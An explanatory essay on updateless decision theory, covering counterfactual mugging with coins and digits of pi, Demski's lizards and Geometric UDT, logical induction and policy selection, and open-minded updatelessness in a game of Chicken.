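In a comment under Demski's post, Dai objected that updating doesn't solve the problem either. An updateful agent might believe in a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and would then avoid apples all its life. A reasonable prior would presumably make both the god and the lizards very unlikely.

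Demski replied that an updateful agent has more remedies. If the god's existence would affect what the agent observes, evidence can lower the god's probability. A prior that favours simple worlds penalizes the god as an extra complication, and the designers of an artificial agent can correct its expectations by direct feedback. Evidence and feedback don't lower the prior weight of the lizards. A preference for simplicity doesn't clearly exclude them either, because lizards who reward refusal in every world can be described without the complication of singling out Earth. If utility has an upper limit, such lizards can offer only a small reward for behaviour in any one world, unless they reward only those who refuse in all of them.

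Dai's god is harder to dismiss than this reply suggests, because a god who never intervenes leaves no evidence either way. But the cases still differ, because the agent on Earth obeys the lizards even though it knows it isn't among them, while the believer doesn't know that he is wrong.

Another commenter pointed out that there may be anti-lizards, who punish whatever the lizards reward. If the agent has no reason to expect more of one kind than the other, it can ignore both. Demski accepted that he had overstated his case but doubted that everything would cancel out, and exact cancellation does seem unlikely. If the lizards have a prior probability of one in a million and the anti-lizards 1% less, a reward or punishment of about $500 billion is enough to make the agent refuse. Under a prior based on program lengths, the two probabilities may differ by more than this.

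### Puppies and rainbows

An updateless agent faces the same difficulty if it has to learn what it should value. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) describes people who are about to build a superintelligent machine and know only that they value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability. If they value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and one full of puppies is worth nothing. If they value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and one full of rainbows is worth nothing. The machine will learn which they value within three seconds of starting.

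UDT never updates on what it finds out, but its best policy can still be to make whatever people turn out to value. This holds as long as UDT uses each hypothesis to judge only what happens in the world where that hypothesis is true. The policy then has an expected value of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

Demski calls a hypothesis a "nosy neighbour" if it also assigns value to what happens in other worlds. A nosy puppy hypothesis counts the puppies the machine makes in the world where people love puppies, plus those it would have made if people had loved rainbows. If both hypotheses count the two worlds equally, always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100.

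| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

With nosy hypotheses, UDT1.1 can make rainbows even when it knows that people love puppies, but in this example the hypotheses have to be very nosy. If they count the other world k times as much as their own, always making rainbows is worth 50(1 + k). This exceeds the 95 from making what people value only if k is above 0.9. If a universe of puppies were worth just 10, making what people value would be worth 55, and for any k above 0.1 the machine would make rainbows whatever it learned about people.

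A utility function that scores a world by the facts in that world can still be nosy, because those facts can include facts about other worlds. Someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world. And if mathematical statements are true or false, the facts in either world include some that describe both worlds in detail. Anyone who cares, as Garrabrant does, about creatures in a simple mathematical world that nobody runs on a computer has nosy values. The designers could give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski objects that human values may well be nosy.

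A commenter asked why always making rainbows would be a mistake. If people care equally about both worlds, the commenter argued, it doesn't matter which one they are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this follows if an even split between puppies and rainbows best describes what people want. But he had in mind people who have definite values and don't know what they are. He thought such people should prefer a policy that does better by their true values, whatever those are.

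The commenter seems to be right about the example as stated. If people really value rainbows and their values are nosy, always making rainbows scores 200 for them, while making what they value scores only 100. Making what people value is at least as good under both hypotheses only if we count just the actual world, which assumes that their values aren't nosy. Demski also posted an earlier draft of his reply, which comes close to conceding this. Still, the designers have a practical reason to worry, because if the puppy hypothesis is true, the machine fills their universe with something worthless to them, even though evidence that could have prevented this was available within three seconds.

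### What learning would require

Demski states a condition that an updateless agent would satisfy if it did learn. Let P₀ be its prior, P₁ what the prior would become after updating on the first observation, P₂ after the second, and so on. An agent satisfies "learning-UDT" if

for every n, there is a time after which all its decisions maximize expected utility by Pₙ.

The condition covers n = 0, so the agent must eventually do what is best under the original prior and under every updated version of it. This is possible only if the same actions eventually become best under all of them. That happens with the umbrella, where each response affects only its own branch, but not with Omega's weekly visits. Paying every week is best under P₀, but once the agent has seen tails, never paying is best under the updated probabilities. No behaviour satisfies both, so learning-UDT is impossible for an agent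 whose prior gives a substantial probability to such a game.

Demski also considers a weaker condition, "eventual learning". At time t, the agent chooses by the beliefs it had after f(t) observations, where f(t) may lag behind t but must grow without limit. For example, an agent might use the beliefs it had at half its present age. If it sees tails at 30, it pays Omega every week until it is 60, for a total of $156,000, and then stops. It can keep paying for new coins at any age, because each new toss is more recent than the beliefs it uses. But the condition also allows f(t) = t, and an agent with no lag updates on the toss and refuses to pay from the first week.

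The two conditions correspond to two ways of getting an updateless agent to learn: choose a prior in which the agent's response in one branch has only a limited effect on other branches, or let the agent eventually update on each piece of evidence. An imaginary critic in Demski's post rejects both. The critic argues that the agent with the restricted prior is deluded unless the world really does limit these effects, and that the agent that eventually updates will want to rewrite itself so that it doesn't update. Demski concedes that nothing in reality forbids Omega's weekly visits. He compares a restricted prior to the usual assumption in learning theory that no single mistake is fatal. This assumption isn't always true, but without it an agent could never safely explore.

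He does not claim that rationality requires eventual learning, and he leaves open whether any rich prior would let UDT learn by itself. A later review of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* states that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning means that the agent eventually stops giving weight to what would have happened in counterfactual worlds. This is too strong for ordinary cases, since an updateless agent learns about urns and umbrellas without difficulty, but it seems right for worlds where responses in different branches affect one another forever.

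### Choosing a date

If a broad prior is dangerous, the agent could replace the prior before all evidence with probabilities that already include some, such as its beliefs at its creation or when it adopts UDT. The choice doesn't affect games with coins the agent hasn't yet heard about, but it does affect how the agent treats old ones. In the following table, every coin lands tails and Omega would have rewarded a payer on heads.

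| When the agent learns of tails | Prior before all evidence | Beliefs at creation | Beliefs at adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into it at creation | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Between creation and adoption | pay | pay | refuse |
| After adoption | pay | pay | pay |

The argument for the earliest date is that others may have predicted the agent's behaviour before it existed, perhaps to decide whether to create it at all. An agent that keeps only the beliefs it had at creation would do badly with such predictors. But a prior that contains no evidence gives the most weight to lizards. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and nobody knows how to work out what an agent using it should do in an ordinary situation.

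For a machine, creation is at least a definite moment, and its designers decide what it knows then. Creation is a less useful starting point for people, since a newborn has no opinion about coins or predictors. The beliefs an agent holds when it adopts UDT are the easiest to identify and the best informed. But if agents keep those beliefs as their prior, two otherwise identical people who adopt UDT a week apart may disagree about whether to pay when the coin was tossed between those two dates, which is hard to justify except as a matter of convenience.

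How one justifies UDT affects which dates are plausible. *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment* treats updateless choice as something like cooperating with one's past self. This doesn't support a date before the agent existed, when there was no self to cooperate with, and it leaves open which of many past selves to cooperate with. If probabilities are instead degrees of caring, the earliest date is natural, because an agent that never stopped caring about the worlds its evidence has excluded has no reason to start from a later list of worlds.

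### Learning before one stops updating

One critic, an algorithmic information theorist, argues for a late date from a designer's point of view. Designers want a machine that does well in the world they live in, which they already know a good deal about. Suppose they know that a coin landed tails last month, but they build a machine that gives heads a probability of one-half and never updates. Omega can then collect $5,200 a year from it for the sake of a world that the designers know is not theirs. The critic calls this a failure of alignment, meaning that the machine doesn't do what its designers want, even if it grows powerful enough to afford the payments. The critic also doubts that a machine that fixes its policy in ignorance would ever become powerful, and concludes that machines should keep updating at least until they know more than we do.

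Designers who are updateless themselves might want the machine to pay, but they would want it to use their prior, which they can't write down. Demski's imaginary critic, who defends UDT for most of the dialogue, grants a similar point about designers who have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster by the standards of the other. The machine will be able to find out which is correct, and nearly everyone would want it to update on what it finds instead of choosing a policy that permanently compromises between the two.

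The strongest argument on the other side is that building an agent to update may seem pointless if it would rewrite itself to stop updating at the first opportunity. This stability argument supports updatelessness only from some date onwards, and that date can be late. The CDT agent that rewrote itself on Monday, for example, became updateless only about later evidence.

The tiling theorems of Demski and colleagues don't change this. They came out seven months after Demski had called UDT's stability a conjecture, but in them the agent judges self-modification by its own prior, so an agent with a foolish prior can meet the theorems' conditions and remain foolish.

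The stability argument does show that learning first is risky if the machine can edit its own code. Such a machine might freeze its policy moments after it starts, when it knows almost nothing, and would then be no better than one built to be updateless. The critic suggests preventing the machine from editing its code until it knows roughly what its designers know, or designing it to distrust early changes to itself. While it is learning, the machine is unstable in the sense that it would rewrite itself if it could. It also gives up an expected $4,950 in every game whose coin it learns about before it stops updating.

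Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how common such games are. The critic thinks they hardly ever occur, and that people have lost nothing by not being updateless, except those who are bad at lying about what they would have done. A program that others can copy and inspect may lose more. Even so, losing money to predictors in the early stages seems a smaller risk than acting forever on a prior that nobody has been able to check. The critic advises people who adopt UDT at all to do so with respect to everything they know at that moment.

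A defender of the earliest date can answer that the excluded worlds may be real. If every mathematical structure exists, there are lizards somewhere, and an agent learns only its own location from evidence. The critic thinks this kind of picture has about a one in three chance of being true, but that a superintelligent reasoner would probably see through it. Even if it were true, that wouldn't settle the matter, because designers may care only about their own world.

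### Partial updating

*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a wiki page that Demski edited in 2026, describes a family of positions that let an agent change its probabilities somewhat without fully updating. Some change the prior when the agent thinks of a new possibility, which is a separate subject. Others gradually take old evidence into account.

A moving date is one way to do this, but it makes the agent's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent that uses the beliefs it had at half its current age is 30, is about to see the toss, and expects Omega's visits to continue until it is 80. It can foresee that after tails it will stop paying at 60. Omega can foresee this too, so after heads the prizes would stop at the same age. By the agent's present beliefs, the 1,040 lost weeks are worth $4,950 each, so ignoring any discount for time, it would pay up to $5.1 million to stop the date from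 moving. A fixed date avoids this inconsistency, but in games like this it never lets the agent learn from anything that happens afterwards.

An agent could instead keep counting an excluded world, but at a reduced weight. Say that after tails it counts the heads world c times as much as its own. It then pays Omega if c × $10,000 is more than $100, so any c above 1% is enough. If the prize were $101, a fully updateless agent would still pay, but this agent would pay only with c above 99%. Many people's intuitions seem to fit this pattern, since they are more willing to make a sacrifice when the counterfactual benefit is much larger than the sacrifice than when the two are nearly equal. If c starts at 1 and halves every year, the agent pays Omega every week for a little over six and a half years, about $34,500 in all, and then stops.

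This agent is inconsistent as well. Suppose c falls to one-half as soon as the agent sees tails, and the prize is $150. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $100 = $25. After tails, the agent values the prize at only 0.5 × $150 = $75, which is less than the $100 it would have to pay, so it refuses. A constant c reduces the lizards' influence by a fixed factor, but a larger reward can make up for that.

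### Bargaining among hypotheses

Demski's own proposal treats the agent's hypotheses as parties to a bargain. His 2024 post illustrates this with an agent that has $500 and will be visited by Omega five times, with every visit depending on the same coin toss. The agent maximizes the product of its final wealth after heads and its final wealth after tails, instead of the average.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
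|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best policy is now to pay twice, whereas ordinary UDT would pay five times. The product comes from John Nash's bargaining solution, in which the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks, meaning what each would get without an agreement. In this illustration, the fallback is $0 in both branches. If the fallback were refusing Omega, which leaves $500 in each branch, the tails branch could only lose from an agreement and the agent would never pay.

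*Geometric UDT* makes the idea precise. It divides the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, and takes as the fallback π_b the policy that an updateful agent would follow. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximizes the product, over all the hypotheses, of

E[U | Hᵢ, π] − E[U | Hᵢ, π_b].

Each factor is the amount by which a policy's score under one hypothesis exceeds the updateful policy's score. In the nosy version of the puppies and rainbows, the updateful policy is to make what people value, which scores 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. Any other mixture raises one score and lowers the other, or leaves both unchanged. No trade can improve both scores, so the machine acts as an updateful one would, learning what people value and making it.

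The method gives a new answer when both hypotheses can gain from a trade. Suppose the two worlds have different resources. In the world where people love puppies, the machine can make puppies worth 30 or rainbows worth 140. In the world where they love rainbows, it can make puppies worth 60 or rainbows worth 80. Both hypotheses are nosy and give the two worlds equal weight.

| Policy | Score if puppies are valuable | Score if rainbows are valuable | Average | Product of gains |
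|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value (fallback) | 30 | 80 | 55 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 220 | 110 | −30 × 140 = −4,200 |
| Always make puppies | 90 | 0 | 45 | 60 × −80 = −4,800 |
| Make what people don't value | 60 | 140 | 100 | 30 × 60 = 1,800 |

Ordinary UDT always makes rainbows, since that has the highest average. Geometric UDT makes puppies where people love rainbows and rainbows where they love puppies. This policy does better than the fallback under both hypotheses, and dividing a world's resources between the two products would not improve the result. An ordinary updateless agent would choose the same policy if its prior gave the puppy hypothesis a probability of two-thirds. Demski calls such a prior "fair", as opposed to the "honest" prior of one-half, which expresses what the agent believes.

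The guarantee that no hypothesis does worse than under updating depends on the assumption about nosiness. If people love puppies, the machine will still fill their universe with rainbows, and their compensation will be the puppies it would have made in a world that doesn't exist. People who turned out to care only about their own world would be worse off than with an updateful machine, unless the designers had included the hypothesis that people care only about their own world.

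The formula also needs repairs. A commenter noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number. In the example, making nothing gives (−30) × (−80) = 2,400, which beats 1,800. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* gives the standard remedy, which is to discard every outcome that leaves a party worse off than its fallback before multiplying. Splitting one hypothesis into two identical ones would also count its gains twice, so Demski suggests raising each factor to the power of the hypothesis's probability. A harder problem is that two hypotheses with exactly opposite values can never both gain. One factor is then always zero or negative, so the agent has no reason to leave the fallback even when every other hypothesis would gain. Demski expects such pairs to be common in machine learning, and suggests requiring agreement only from a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the true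 one.

The results also depend on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If "the coin landed heads" and "the coin landed tails" are separate hypotheses, paying Omega loses money under the second, so Geometric UDT refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both outcomes of a fair coin, paying has an expected gain of $4,950, so Geometric UDT pays, every week if Omega keeps coming. The agent is in effect updateless about differences within a hypothesis, but it won't accept a loss under one hypothesis for a gain under another. The division of the prior therefore determines much of what the agent is updateless about.

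The lizards also remain a problem. Demski's lizards reward updating, so the fallback already gives them all they want. Paying Omega on Earth would lower the score under the lizard hypothesis, so that hypothesis can block the payment however improbable the lizards are. If the lizards instead demanded a pointless ritual on Earth, the agent could ignore them, because an updateful agent would do the same and they would get nothing under the fallback either.

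## A digit of pi instead of a coin: updatelessness about logical facts

So far, the updateless agent has used its prior for facts it learns by observation. Now suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been odd. Omega can let the agent choose the digit's position before explaining the game, to show that it hasn't picked a digit it knows to be odd.

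An agent with no time to compute the digit can reason much as it did about the coin. It has no reason to expect odd rather than even, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950. But the coin could have landed heads, and a person might care about that world in the way Dai suggested. If the digit is odd, a world where it is even contradicts the definition of pi, and caring about every possible world gives no reason to care about an impossible one. The agent may also be able to compute the digit before deciding whether to pay, and so learn which case it is in without observing anything new.

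### Acting on one's own computation

In a 2009 exchange with Nesov, Dai argued that an agent that can compute the digit should act on the result. Suppose that when Omega asks for money, the agent computes the digit, refuses if it is odd, and pays if it is even. The even case matters even though Omega asks the real agent only when the digit is odd. When the digit is even, Omega has to predict what the agent would do, and it might do so by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that the digit is odd. The simulated agent computes the digit, gets an even number and pays, so the real agent receives $10,000. When the digit is odd, the real agent finds this out and keeps its $100. The rule never loses money and has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000.

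Nesov replied that this is the wrong simulation. Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were odd, and in that case the agent's computation of the digit would also come out odd. The agent would then refuse to pay, so Omega pays it nothing.

| Policy | Omega leaves the agent's computation alone | Omega makes the computation come out odd |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
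| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Compute, and pay only if the digit is even | $5,000 | $0 |

The value of Dai's rule therefore depends on what Omega simulates. If the agent assigns probability s to Omega leaving its computation alone, the rule is worth $5,000 × s on average, which beats always paying only if s is above 99%. An agent that can compute the digit gains at most $50 on average by doing so, and risks losing nearly $5,000.

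### A market in unproved statements

To be updateless about the digit, the agent must evaluate policies by the probabilities it held before it computed the digit. Standard decision theory doesn't allow for such probabilities. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent can perform all the relevant computations, which means it would already know every digit of pi.

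Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, fills this gap with an imaginary market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are computer programs with limited running time, and a separate process gradually proves theorems. The market sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the price of "this digit is odd" stayed at 70 cents for digits too distant to compute, a trader could sell one share for each digit, pay out $1 about half the time, and gain 20 cents per digit on average. The price therefore has to settle near 50 cents. It rises to $1 once the theorem-proving process shows that the digit is odd.

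This guarantee applies only in the long run, and the early prices can be almost anything. An early market might put the probability of an odd digit at 99.5%. Paying Omega would then have an expected value of 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, and an agent that kept using those prices would refuse. Early prices could just as easily be wrong about what Omega rewards. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible" and doubt that it makes sense to do what one would have committed to that early.

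With a coin, the agent could replace a foolish prior with the better-informed beliefs it held later, but before the toss. When Omega uses a digit of pi instead, the agent can improve its beliefs only by computing, and by the time it has computed enough to have sensible beliefs about Omega, it may already know the digit.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), by Garrabrant, describes the same difficulty as a problem of instructing one's later selves. In the usual models of a coin toss, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start, so it can write down a response to every observation for its later selves to follow without thinking. An agent that is still learning mathematics will have later selves who reason better than it does. It can't list their responses in advance, so it has to write a program that directs a reasoner it does not understand. Garrabrant compares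 this to people trying to direct an AI more powerful than themselves.

### Choosing a policy early and acting late

Demski first attempted a solution in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*. That proposal assumed a system of axioms that could be trusted to prove how much utility an agent would have obtained with a different strategy, and nobody has such a system. His later proposal, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), needs only conditional expectations from a logical inductor at two stages.

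The agent first runs the inductor briefly, say for a thousand steps, and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy. The policy is a program that maps the beliefs from a much longer run, say a million steps, to an act. The agent then finishes the long run and takes the act that the policy returns. In general, if the long run has n steps, the short one has f(n), where f grows without limit but much more slowly than n.

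Suppose the digit of pi takes 50,000 steps to compute, and Omega wants to know what the agent would do on finding the digit odd. After a thousand steps, the inductor still gives odd a probability of about one-half, so the agent chooses the policy of paying. After a million steps, it knows that the digit is odd, and it pays anyway. If the digit takes only 500 steps to compute, the agent knows it by the end of the short run and refuses to pay when it is odd. With a shorter first run, the agent would pay in this case too, but it would choose its policy with cruder beliefs. Demski considers this a real trade-off, because an agent that pays when the digit is easier to compute has "to accept crazier possibilities".

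The method also helps in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing time than the predictor. An agent that thinks for as long as it can before choosing will work out the predictor's forecast, treat it as settled, and take both boxes. A predictor that expects this leaves the closed box empty. An agent that selects its policy early doesn't yet know the forecast. If the predictor has time to follow this shorter computation, the agent can choose to take only the closed box and count on the predictor to foresee it. When the predictor fills the box for any agent at least 95% likely to take only that box, the best policy is to do so just over 95% of the time. The agent then gets the million every time and an extra $1,000 almost 5% of the time, for an average of nearly $1,000,050.

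In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs a program only after checking that it will plant flowers. Planting them lowers the program's utility, but by less than never having existed would. The program plants the flowers if it selects its policy before working out that it exists. If it starts with axioms about itself or with sense data, it may work this out before it selects a policy.

Policy selection fails on at least one problem. The agent has to try unpromising acts occasionally, or it would never learn what they do. In this problem, a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as one of these trials. An agent that initially distrusts the bridge crosses only as a trial, so every crossing it experiences confirms its distrust. Demski also sketches a proof that an agent with no initial distrust would eventually stop crossing, however slowly f grows, but he had not checked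 the proof in detail, and a commenter doubted it.

Because f keeps growing, the short run eventually covers any particular digit, much as the moving date eventually included old observations. If Omega asked about the same digit every week, the agent would pay until the short run covered that digit, and then stop.

Demski calls his method a "dirty trick", mainly because it offers no guidance on how fast f should grow. One reader suggested adding a stage in which a very short run chooses how to use the short run. Another, who had tried something similar, replied that each extra stage protects the agent from learning too much but leaves the first decision to a sillier version of the agent. To get the timing right in every case, the agent would have to know in advance which facts it is better off ignoring, and finding that out takes thought. This seems right as an objection to a universal rule,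 but it leaves open whether some choice of f works well enough for the problems an agent will actually meet.

### An inductor that already knows the digits

Garrabrant tried a different kind of prior, the universal inductor, described in the post *universal inductors*. A universal inductor is a probability distribution at every finite stage, whereas an ordinary logical inductor is guaranteed to become one only in the limit. A universal inductor is also given no theorems, so the only way to make it take a theorem into account is to condition on that theorem. This looked promising for updatelessness because the agent could keep the unconditioned distribution as its prior, let a separate process produce logical facts, and choose the best policy for responding to them.

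The attempt failed on counterfactual mugging. A universal inductor gives more weight to strings of digits with shorter descriptions, and a short program generates all the digits of pi. A string that follows pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer description, to specify where the change occurs. Specifying an arbitrary place among the first trillion digits takes about 40 bits, so if each extra bit halves a string's weight, the altered string has about a trillionth of the weight of pi. A powerful universal inductor is therefore nearly certain of the distant digits before it has seen any theorems. Garrabrant concluded that such an inductor can be uncertain about which mathematical theory applies to it, whereas the puzzle requires uncertainty about what a computation will return.

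*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a later post based largely on a discussion with Demski, examines what such an inductor would do when Omega asks about the digit. The inductor in effect follows Dai's rule. If it expects an even digit, it adopts a policy of paying, which it expects to cost almost nothing and to earn the prize. If it expects an odd digit, it refuses to pay.

The post argues that Omega has no clean way to fool the inductor about the digit. The inductor uses every efficient method for computing pi, including encrypted methods, ones nobody has invented yet, and programs that check themselves for tampering. Making them all return the same wrong digit would mean changing more and more of mathematics. Suppose Omega alters only the methods it recognizes. A reasoner that relies mostly on those methods finds an odd digit in Omega's simulation and refuses to pay. Another that relies on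 obscure methods still finds an even digit and pays. When the digit really is even, Omega rewards only the second reasoner, although both hold the same beliefs outside the simulation. The post calls this an unfair problem because the reward depends on how each reasoner thinks.

That is a good objection to an Omega that edits the agent's reasoning, but Omega may not need to do so. Omega could look at how the agent behaved when other digits were odd and assume that the agent would treat this one the same way. This requires no impossible arithmetic, and an agent that refused to pay after computing those other digits would still lose the prize. So the digit version can be as fair as the original puzzle, at least when Omega judges the agent's general tendency.

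The post also suggests that the lesson of the demonstration flips applies to mathematics. The agent should work out and use every fact that stays the same in the predictor's "what if", and choose its policy before learning the rest. The post's proof uses ordinary probabilities, so the rule is only suggestive for logical inductors.

### Treating a change of mind as an observation

In 2023, Martín Soto worked with Demski on algorithms for agents that are updateless about logic. *Martín Soto CV* lists the resulting technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, with Alex Appel as a third author. They wanted an agent that never benefits from a commitment device, even as it keeps learning mathematics. They added conditions to logical induction that let them define a version of UDT, but Demski and colleagues later wrote that this version was "not a very good one" and that the work had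 not produced a tiling theorem.

Soto came to think that the goal itself was the problem. In his view, learning helps an agent respond better to its situation, while not updating helps it cooperate with versions of itself in other situations. The framework left open which facts the agent should update on, and he doubts that any theory can settle this for every prior. The agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on all the facts, the agent has already updated on them. Otherwise, it has followed a policy that it chose in ignorance.

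An agent that knows exactly how a fact will be useful can avoid the dilemma. If it needs the digit only to answer a quiz show question, it can resolve to compute the digit on the show, give the answer and then forget it. This doesn't work for most mathematical knowledge, which is useful in ways that nobody can list beforehand.

Planning for what one may compute also raises a technical problem. UDT normally starts with a list of possible observations, but an agent can change its beliefs by thinking, without observing anything new. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete list of probabilities as its observation, so a policy assigns an act to each possible list. UDT then requires a probability for each list. But a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at any one time, and a statement that spells out all those probabilities would be far longer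 than any of them, so the inductor would not yet have assigned it a probability.

Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished repair by Sam Eisenstat, which he called Bayesian logical induction. The market prices short statements as before, and extra rules govern the long ones. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's price list will be Q, its probability for any statement must equal that statement's price in Q. Each statement's price today must also equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by how likely each list is.

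For example, suppose "the digit is odd" is priced at 50% today. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the price will still be 50% tomorrow, a 10% chance that it will be 100%, and a 10% chance that it will be 0%. The average is 0.8 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 50%, so these beliefs satisfy the rule. The agent's change of mind now counts as ordinary updating on tomorrow's prices, and UDT can plan a response to each possible price.

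These rules permit some bad solutions. An agent could satisfy them by being certain that its prices will never change, and so give probability zero to every change that actually happens. The rules also don't ensure that the agent has sensible beliefs about the effects of its own responses. Demski and colleagues suggest requiring that the expected value of a sum equal the sum of the expected values. They add a condition proposed by Soto, that an agent confident of a general law should be equally confident of each instance, even those that take very long to state. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT1 work with logical uncertainty. The unsigned manuscript *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relies on these conditions.

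Eisenstat's construction lets an agent plan for its own future beliefs, but it doesn't improve the early beliefs the agent uses for planning. Demski and colleagues want a prior under which the agent acts as if it had updated on its computations whenever that is advantageous, but they do not yet know how to get one.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

One of Soto's readers proposed a compromise in which the agent updates on everything it computes but not on what it observes. It would still pay Omega after a coin toss and take one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. The main attraction is that the agent is never penalized for thinking. An agent that is updateless about logic may want to fix its policy before it has thought much, for fear of what it might work out. The reader disliked the consequences of this so much that updating fully on logic seemed better, even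 with some drawbacks.

With the digit of pi, the compromise amounts to Dai's rule, so it earns nothing if Omega wants to know what the agent would do on finding the digit odd. In that case, the compromise does penalize thinking. An agent that has not computed the digit would pay when asked, which is worth $4,950 in advance, so it should be willing to give up almost that much to avoid computing the digit. The reader accepted such losses because such games are probably rare and an agent that saw one coming could commit itself beforehand. Soto answered that the agent would have to choose the commitment before doing much thinking, so it might choose badly.

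One of his two objections to the compromise itself was that no sharp line separates computations from observations, a point he traced to the philosopher W. V. Quine. The reader replied that one can define the agent by a prior over universes and a channel for observations, and count whatever happens inside the agent as computation. Another commenter pointed out that unlimited computing power would remove all uncertainty about pi but not all uncertainty about the world.

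These replies draw a line between what an agent computes and what it observes, but the line sometimes falls in an odd place. An agent that works out the digit itself updates on it and refuses to pay. If the same agent reads the digit off a pocket calculator, that counts as an observation, so it keeps its old probabilities and pays. A coin can cause similar trouble. If the agent's prior already includes the laws of physics and the exact motion of Omega's hand, working out that the coin will land tails is a computation, and the agent refuses to pay in Nesov's original puzzle. Soto himself was unsure that the difficulty mattered in practice, and was willing to suppose that all advanced machines would draw the line in the same place.

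His more serious objection was that other agents might not accept the compromise and could exploit those who did. Suppose two machines must agree on how to divide $10, and get nothing if they fail. One resolves to demand $9 before working out how the other reasons. The other predicts this demand, treats it as fixed and accepts $1. Soto said he would gladly update on logic if he were sure that everyone else would too, but he thought this unlikely, since different machines may start with very different priors and commit early. The reader answered that bargaining seemed to show why being updateless about logic is dangerous, not why it is useful. It can be both, because a machine that demands $9 does well against one that updates on logic but gets nothing against another that also demands $9.

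## Possibilities the agent had not thought of: open-minded updatelessness

An agent that hasn't computed a digit of pi still knows that the digit is odd or even, so it can give each answer a probability and plan for both, but it can't plan for a possibility it hasn't thought of. Demski's lizards were a problem because a broad prior contains strange worlds, but a prior can also leave out worlds that matter.

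Philosophers call it awareness growth when someone conceives of a possibility for the first time. This differs from learning evidence and from working out what one's beliefs imply. For example, a woman's awareness grows when it first occurs to her that she might be living in a computer simulation. If she then follows an argument that, on certain assumptions, she is probably in one, she is working out what her beliefs imply. If she saw the sky flicker like a faulty screen, she would be learning evidence.

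Many real changes of mind combine awareness growth with revised beliefs about possibilities already considered. Few people would think of the law F = ma before they study Newton's physics, so learning it is awareness growth. But a student may already have imagined an object that keeps moving forever after a push in empty space, and thought it unlikely. Awareness can also grow without affecting any decision. A forecaster who estimates the chance of a change of regime from past frequencies may never have thought of natural disasters as a cause. If disasters caused some of the past changes, her estimate already allows for them.

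Ordinary updating can't give a new possibility a positive probability. An agent who is certain that either X or Y is true stays certain of this whatever she conditions on. If she then thinks of Z, which excludes both, conditioning leaves Z with a probability of zero, so she needs a new prior over a larger set of possibilities.

### A predictor that always dares

In their 2023 post *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin use the game of Chicken to ask what an updateless agent should do in this position. Alice and a predictor drive straight at each other, and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before choosing hers. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash.

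A normal predictor forecasts Alice's policy perfectly and does what is best for itself. It swerves if she would dare whatever it did, and it dares if she would swerve on seeing it dare. Against a normal predictor, Alice therefore gets 0 if her policy is always to dare and −1 if her policy is to swerve when it dares.

A "crazy" predictor dares whatever Alice's policy is. If c is the prior probability that she faces one, her policies are worth

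never giving way: (1 − c) × 0 + c × (−10) = −10c

giving way: −1, because both types then dare.

Giving way is better if c is above 1/10. This is an ordinary problem for UDT as long as Alice knows about both types.

Suppose that she has never thought of the crazy type. She commits herself to never giving way and is certain that the predictor will swerve. It dares, and she realizes only then that some predictors might dare regardless. Macé and his co-authors say that the crazy type may be unlikely in this game. They find it more plausible that a bargaining partner has committed itself because of a view of fairness that the agent never considered. They worry that an early, powerful AI system might make a disastrous commitment before it had thought of such possibilities.

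A closed-mindedly updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps its plan. Alice then drives into a predictor that won't move. Sometimes closed-mindedness gives no answer, such as when the agent discovers a rule that forbids the act it had planned.

An open-mindedly updateless agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. If Alice thinks she should have treated the two types as equally likely, never giving way is worth −5, so she swerves.

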